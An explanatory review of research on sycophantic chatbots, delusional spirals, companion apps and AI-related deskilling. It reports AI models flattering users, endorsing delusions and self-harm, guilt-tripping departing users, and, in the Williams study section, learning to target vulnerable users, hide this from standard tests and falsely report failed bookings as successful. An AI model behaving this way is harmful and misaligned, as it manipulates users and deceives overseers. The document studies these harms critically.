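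Warnings don't seem to protect people either. Naaman's team told participants before or after the writing task that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The warning and labels in the book experiment doubled the detection score but hardly changed what people chose. People who know that an assistant is slanted still don't know what it left out, or what they would have thought without it. As a precaution, Naaman told Science News, he writes down some thoughts before asking an AI for help. This is sensible for people who already have a view, but many people ask an assistant because they don't have one yet.

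## Excessive agreement and beliefs that escalate

A chatbot can also change what people believe without being given a side to argue. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when that makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic model strengthens each user's existing beliefs without having to steer the conversation to a topic. Because users' beliefs differ, its answers may show no overall slant.

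### Why training on approval produces agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. In the first, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, software scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

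A simplified version with two signals shows why the balance between them matters:

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

Here w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone shares a weak business plan. A frank reply gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.58. If w is 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68, although the developer never asked for flattery.

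People seem to prefer agreement even when disagreement would make them think harder, though the numbers are only illustrative. Hall and Hart tested this with 438 people in an experiment published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), each participant picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

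People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The feeling of having learned more is self-reported, but the longer replies are some evidence that they engaged more with the problem. The popular model had about the same effects on enjoyment and mental effort as the affirming one. Training a model on these people's ratings would train it to affirm them.

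### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of trouble with GPT-4o. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

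OpenAI says the updated model went beyond flattering people, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had found no serious problem. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions.

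A/B tests that count approval are a poor way to catch sycophancy, because users approve of it. In its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release.

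### When a system can change what people want

Using longer-term feedback as a remedy creates another problem if the system can change the people who give the feedback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. In the paper's framework, a person has a "cognitive state", which includes any beliefs, emotions and preferences that affect how they judge the system, and the system's actions can change that state.

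A natural goal is to add up the person's satisfaction as they feel it at each step:

total = (step 1, as judged by the person at step 1) + (step 2, as judged by the person at step 2) + …

In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he has, he becomes a believer and wants more. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives these scores:

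| Step | Bob's state when he judges the step | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't want conspiracy theories | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Believer | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Believer | +100 | +100 |

Converting Bob gains the system nothing over two steps, but it is the best policy over three or more, even though the original Bob would have objected.

Other scoring methods fail in different ways. If the system always uses Bob's original preferences, it leaves him alone in this example. But if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one and steer him back to belief if he began to doubt. If it uses only his final opinion, converting him raises the score immediately, because the converted Bob approves of what happened. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings resembles this last method, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have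 persuaded them to like it.

A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to persuade people slowly, but it may still choose clickbait, which people enjoy now and regret later. The most cautious rule in the paper allows the system to act only if every possible version of Bob would prefer the result to inaction, and in Bob's case no action meets that standard. The researchers compare eight goals and find serious faults in each.

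We can't tell from the numbers alone that the original Bob is right and the believer wrong. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most parents would want that child's teacher to persist. Someone therefore has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, as with the "authentic values" in Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment.

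### Training on simulated users

A theoretical incentive may not affect a real model, because the model might never learn the harmful strategy during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) tested whether a model would learn it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

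Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told the customer the booking had succeeded. It also left out the drawbacks of risky plans and agreed with extreme political opinions.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore ran a version of the therapy-style conversations in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else ordinary advice.

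Targeting of this kind is hard to find. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no one from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the targeted model and the original.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

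The researchers used small models from 2024, chose situations in which they expected trouble, and had no real users. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people of wrong answers. The GPT-4o update five months later partly confirms their results with real users, because thumbs-up data probably made a widely used model more sycophantic. But OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, so the update does not show that ordinary feedback teaches a commercial model to single out vulnerable people.

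### The loop inside a conversation

Training explains why a model tends to agree in the first place. Within a long conversation, agreement can then feed on itself without any further training:

1. The user mentions a suspicion.
2. The model endorses it and perhaps adds a reason.
3. The user becomes more confident and puts the suspicion more strongly.
4. The model writes its next reply from the whole conversation so far, which now includes the stronger claim and its own endorsement.

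In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues simulated this loop with a user who had noticed that coworkers hadn't invited them to lunch. The user wondered whether this was deliberate but added, "Maybe I'm overthinking this". Messages from both sides grew more suspicious as the conversation went on. A language model also played the user, so the simulation shows how the loop can run but not how readily a person would be drawn into it.

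The loop depends partly on how much the chatbot retains. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, long conversations and stored details about the user can make a model more likely to mirror that user's views. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

### How a rational person could spiral

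*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that careful thinking is not enough to keep a user safe. The paper simulates a user who is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates their beliefs on evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round the user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then mentions a piece of evidence. Evidence points towards the truth 60 per cent of the time and away from it 40 per cent of the time. The user knows these rates but assumes the chatbot picks its evidence impartially.

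Imagine that the user starts at 50 per cent, happens to voice the fear that vaccines are dangerous, and gets a reply that supports it. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the danger becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

A user who is 60 per cent sure the fear is true is more likely to voice it again. If they do, and the chatbot agrees again, the belief rises to 69 per cent. Once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12, the user is more than 99 per cent sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

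They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood. The other half became sure of the truth only because they had happened to voice it early. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so sycophancy had an effect beyond that of inaccuracy alone.

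A ban on false statements reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a chatbot can still choose which true evidence to report. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that the chatbot has two true pieces of evidence in each round and reports one that agrees with what the user said whenever it can. When the user voices the fear, the chance that at least one piece supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. When the user voices the truth, the chatbot reports evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, and the chance of that is 0.4², or 16 per cent. Once the user is more than about 71 per cent sure of the danger, most replies will therefore support the false belief. An impartial chatbot would support it in only 40 per cent of replies, whatever the user thought.

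Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how sycophantic, spiralled much less often. Such a user could easily detect a very sycophantic chatbot, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, the user still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. For warned users, a chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

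Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which seems too strong. A stubborn or inattentive person might ignore the chatbot altogether, and most people also hear from friends, doctors and the news, none of which the simulation includes. The model shows that spirals do not require stupidity or illness, but it does not estimate how many people will experience one.

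### What agreement does in an ordinary quarrel

The best experiments on sycophancy involve everyday conflicts between people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 leading models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models affirmed what the user had done 49 per cent more often. This is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In a separate set of prompts describing deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct, the models endorsed the conduct 47 per cent of the time (Stanford University, 2026).

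The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After one interaction, people given the sycophantic model were more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that the model's agreement caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do and did not follow the relationships afterwards.

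In an exploratory analysis in the paper's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective, which may be one reason for the effect. In the opening case, an assistant that calls the friend "toxic" after two cancelled dinners hasn't considered why the friend cancelled.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in users' ratings of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. Stanford University reports that Cheng's participants also thought the two kinds of model equally objective, so they had little reason to discount advice that suited them. Cheng's team tried giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone and telling some people that the advice came from an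 AI, but The Decoder reports that neither measure stopped the advice from affecting how people judged the conflict.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which about 3,300 people discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with models including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot also made people's political attitudes more extreme. None of these studies shows whether months of such conversations would have a larger effect, but Cheng's results suggest that people who receive flattering advice will come back for more.

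### Logs from people who became delusional

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Chandra and colleagues recount that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot was being sycophantic, but this did not stop his beliefs from escalating.

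*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the full logs of 19 people in similar situations. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers described 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a language model label every message for these behaviours. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

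More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. Typically it rephrased what the user had said, called it unique and claimed it had enormous implications. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as conscious. Conversations tended to continue for longer after such messages, and after either side declared romantic interest.

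Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The sample was highly selective. Participants came through a survey seeking people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. That is reasonable for a study of what delusional conversations look like, but without ordinary conversations for comparison, the 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret, especially as the definition of sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms,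 notes that writers on AI and delusions use "sycophancy" for several things, including agreeing with a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring the user's emotions.

A follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), examined who was influencing whom. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the logs, one in which only the user influenced the chatbot and one in which each influenced the other. The two-way model fitted far better (a test statistic of 2,988, where about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level).

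This is the best evidence so far that the loop occurs in real conversations. But the chatbots' replies were not randomly assigned, so another cause, such as a worsening illness or several nights without sleep, could explain part of the pattern.

### Whether chatbots create delusions or attract them

An alarming chatbot transcript could have any of three explanations. The chatbot might have created a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might have worsened or sped up an illness that had already begun. Or the person might already have been delusional and just told the chatbot about it, as they might once have written to a newspaper.

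Reported cases can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project documented, along with 14 deaths linked to delusional spirals and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases came to attention because a chatbot was involved. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 people a year would develop psychosis without any chatbot. Among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, that would be 240,000 people a year, and many of them might well tell ChatGPT what they believed. The documented cases could all come from this group, or they could be a small fraction of a much larger number that chatbots caused. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania has the same limitation because it doesn't identify causes.

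Individual histories are also often ambiguous. Torres was taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* names substance use as a cause in its title. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often look up their strange experiences online. They may now ask a chatbot instead, so heavy use could be an early sign of illness rather than its cause. The same review found only seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual and one a test of chatbots on simulated users.

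Lawsuits may eventually make more records public, but a court's decision about whether a company is responsible for one person's injury is little evidence of how often such injuries happen. Moore was suitably careful in Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

That weaker claim is still serious. Even if Torres would have become delusional anyway, a chatbot that advised him to take more ketamine and have less contact with his family could have made the episode much more dangerous. Cheng's randomised experiments also show that a chatbot's agreement can distort the judgement of people with no sign of illness, although the measured distortions were far milder than a delusion.

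### What newer models do better

Some models now resist plain falsehoods very well. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test of seven models in which the user kept insisting on a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. The best model affirmed the claim in 0.08 per cent of its replies and the worst in 12.3 per cent, while some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. The gap between the best and worst models and GPT-5.2's near-total refusal to promote conspiracy theories both suggest that developers can do a lot about the problem.

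There is less evidence of progress for users who are already delusional. About 12 per cent of the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed were with GPT-5, which still showed sycophancy and endorsed delusions. They had too little data to say whether it did so less than GPT-4o. Simple instructions may help. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut the number of replies endorsing delusions by 73.8 per cent.

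There is less sign of improvement in personal advice, where a model usually has only the user's side and no facts to check it against. The popular chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment still affected people much as the deliberately affirming one did. A developer could make its chatbot more challenging by default, but the experiment suggests people would enjoy it less and be less inclined to return.

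## Emotional reliance and loss of skill

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to depend on it even if it never changes what they believe. Some rely on it for company, talking to it each evening instead of phoning a friend. Others rely on it for help with a task and can no longer do the task well without it. The assistant in the opening case provided both company and help, since it sympathised about the friend and wrote the messages to the sister.

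When someone hands a hard task to an AI, they get less practice at it, find it harder the next time and have more reason to hand it over again. Reliance on AI for company can grow in a similar way if chatting replaces time with people, because friendships weaken without contact. It can also grow through attachment. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in gambling and drug addiction the wanting can persist after the pleasure has faded.

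Questionnaires often fail to distinguish emotional dependence on AI from functional dependence, which is reliance on it to get things done. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse the two in how they ask about craving and withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes work that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. But a programmer might feel the same way about losing a good keyboard simply because they rely on it for work.

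### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. It also randomly assigned people to choose their own subjects, get a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or get an impersonal one (such as how history shaped technology).

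These assignments made little difference. Users of the engaging voice ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent than text users, by an estimated 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4), but also slightly less dependent.

Even these small differences are uncertain, because the researchers adjusted them for the time people spent chatting, which the voices affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

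The trial's best-known result is a correlation. People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how long people chatted, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have turned to ChatGPT because of it. Even the heaviest use in the trial was fairly light, at about 28 minutes a day, and the average was about five minutes.

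Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The trial can compare kinds of chatbot, but it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

### Models that act like friends

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model acted as if it wanted to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Multiplying the vector by +1 made the open model Llama 3.1 70B warm, humorous and inclined to share "feelings" and claim life experiences, while multiplying it by −1 made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five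 strengths of the vector, which participants could not change through anything they said to the model.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults chatted with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (either personal and emotional matters or public policy) and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship in future. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and faster with the warmer models. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking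 models than with relationship-avoiding ones.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. Comparing people who discussed different subjects gives better evidence that reliance builds up. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People assigned to emotional subjects scored 7.2 points higher than those assigned to policy in the first week, and 10.1 points higher by the fourth. Because the subjects were assigned at random, the conversations probably caused the difference.

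Memory of earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of +0.5 and fell when the model became too effusive. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 matched a dose of about +0.3, so making such a model somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment.

After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking models were more attached to them on average, but had no measurable benefit or harm. Their emotional health differed from that of people who used relationship-avoiding models by 0.00 SD (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was also close to zero. People who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy.

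Kirk and colleagues also looked for a vulnerable minority. They found that 23 per cent of participants came to miss the AI more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency. But 68 per cent of participants missed it more and 41 per cent liked it less, so 28 per cent would be expected to show both if the two changes were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was about one extra person for every 11. The pattern still describes only feelings about a chatbot, which someone could have while the rest of their life went well.

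The effect of exposure time is less certain. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their interest in future companionship. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In the month-long trial 44 per cent did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But the researchers recruited separately for each trial rather than randomly assigning people between them, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

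### Chatbots that object to goodbye

Companies that sell companionship may profit directly from attachment, because many earn money from subscriptions and adverts. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand.

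An audit of six apps found that 31 per cent of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this. Across the other five apps the rate was 37.4 per cent, ranging from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. Because a model played the user and each chat was short, the audit doesn't show how often real customers meet such replies. It does show that the pressure can start within minutes, before any relationship has formed, and that an app can avoid using it.

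To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each person then sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
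| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics worked, and enjoyment did not explain why. The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the clingy and controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43 per cent, the person was polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

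Several of these replies are manipulation by the definition adopted earlier, because they exploit politeness or guilt to override a decision the user has just announced. But staying an extra minute is not dependence, and in a further experiment, people who encountered the tactics were more inclined to abandon the app. A message filter could also catch most of these replies, since each follows a recognisable cue, but it would let through a month of warm, polite conversations like those in Kirk's trial.

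### Relief, and how far the evidence goes

Companion chatbots can also help. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one part of that research, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes students and other users who felt less isolated or used a chatbot to practise conversation.

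This is consistent with the longer trials, because fifteen minutes of attention can make an evening less lonely without changing how many friends a person has. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking models improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not extend to general wellbeing. A series of better evenings may be well worth having for someone who is housebound or recently bereaved, but someone who would otherwise have gone out would lose more than they gained.

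Surveys can't establish which of these is more common. The scoping review on mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey in which Replika users who valued the relationship more also reported more withdrawal symptoms. But the survey had only 123 respondents, and the researchers found them in social media groups for companion chatbots, where devoted users gather.

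Reviewers have therefore been reluctant to speak of addiction. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when AI companions change or disappear, the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on these companions as a clinical disorder. Deyu Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 publications on dependence and related ideas. Only 22 reported new data, and Yan rated the evidence in six of those as moderately strong.

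Strong affection for a chatbot is a poor test of harm, since people are also strongly attached to pets and fictional characters. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, proposes looking instead for people who repeatedly cannot adapt when a particular AI changes, and who suffer lasting distress or disruption to daily life as a result. The proposed test would distinguish someone who is sad for a day after an update from someone who stops going to work. Some users may well be harmed this badly even if the average effect is zero, and a four-week trial of the general public would include few of them.

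### Learning with an AI, then working without it

Loss of skill is easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what a person can do. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this at a large high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost, the experiment covered nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

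During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so the tutor largely prevented the harm. Practice grades were therefore a poor guide to learning. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication.

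Adults show a similar but smaller effect after a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The software then removed the chatbot without warning and gave them three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

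This first experiment exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. This excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak students in the AI group. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

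Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had warmed up by solving 11 problems unaided. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had lost the AI's help had little reason to keep trying. The experiment is good evidence that people who copy answers miss out on practice, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage to ability or willpower. Still, Liu and colleagues reasonably worry about the effect of repeating such sessions every day.

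How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they cared more about learning.

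### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied learning on the job in an experiment at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

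The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them, which was frustrating but seems to have helped them learn. This gap is the most worrying in practice because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes.

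Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. The groups that had the AI write everything, gradually handed over the work or repeatedly asked it to fix their code had average scores between 24 and 39 per cent. Those that asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. The highest-scoring group let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, but that group had only two members, and no group had more than seven. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the higher scores may reflect better programmers asking better questions.

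The quiz came right after the task, so it measured only what people had learned in that hour. Programmers who needed Trio every day might catch up within a week. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Today's coding agents can do a whole task with hardly any questions from the user, which would probably leave the user even less to learn from.

Small experiments like this are hard to run outside a controlled setting because people don't want to work without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent in the next pilot. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

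*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied practice over a longer period in competitive programming, where major contests forbid AI. Yao looked for signs of AI use in online practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among recent entrants who reached a leading university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards these patterns did better without AI. Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to practise more effectively and screen out those who use it in place of practice. Some of them may instead have simply become better programmers, which would also lead them to solve more problems at the first attempt. Either way, results from contestants who qualified are weak evidence about those who did not.

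### Losing a skill already learned

All these experiments concern skills that people were learning or had not recently practised. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that years of experience may not protect experts. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

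The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over that winter could have contributed. In a specialist's commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the two groups of patients differed and that statistical adjustment may not have corrected for this. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. If the clinics were busier after the AI arrived, hurried examinations could explain the result. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous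 kind, did not change.

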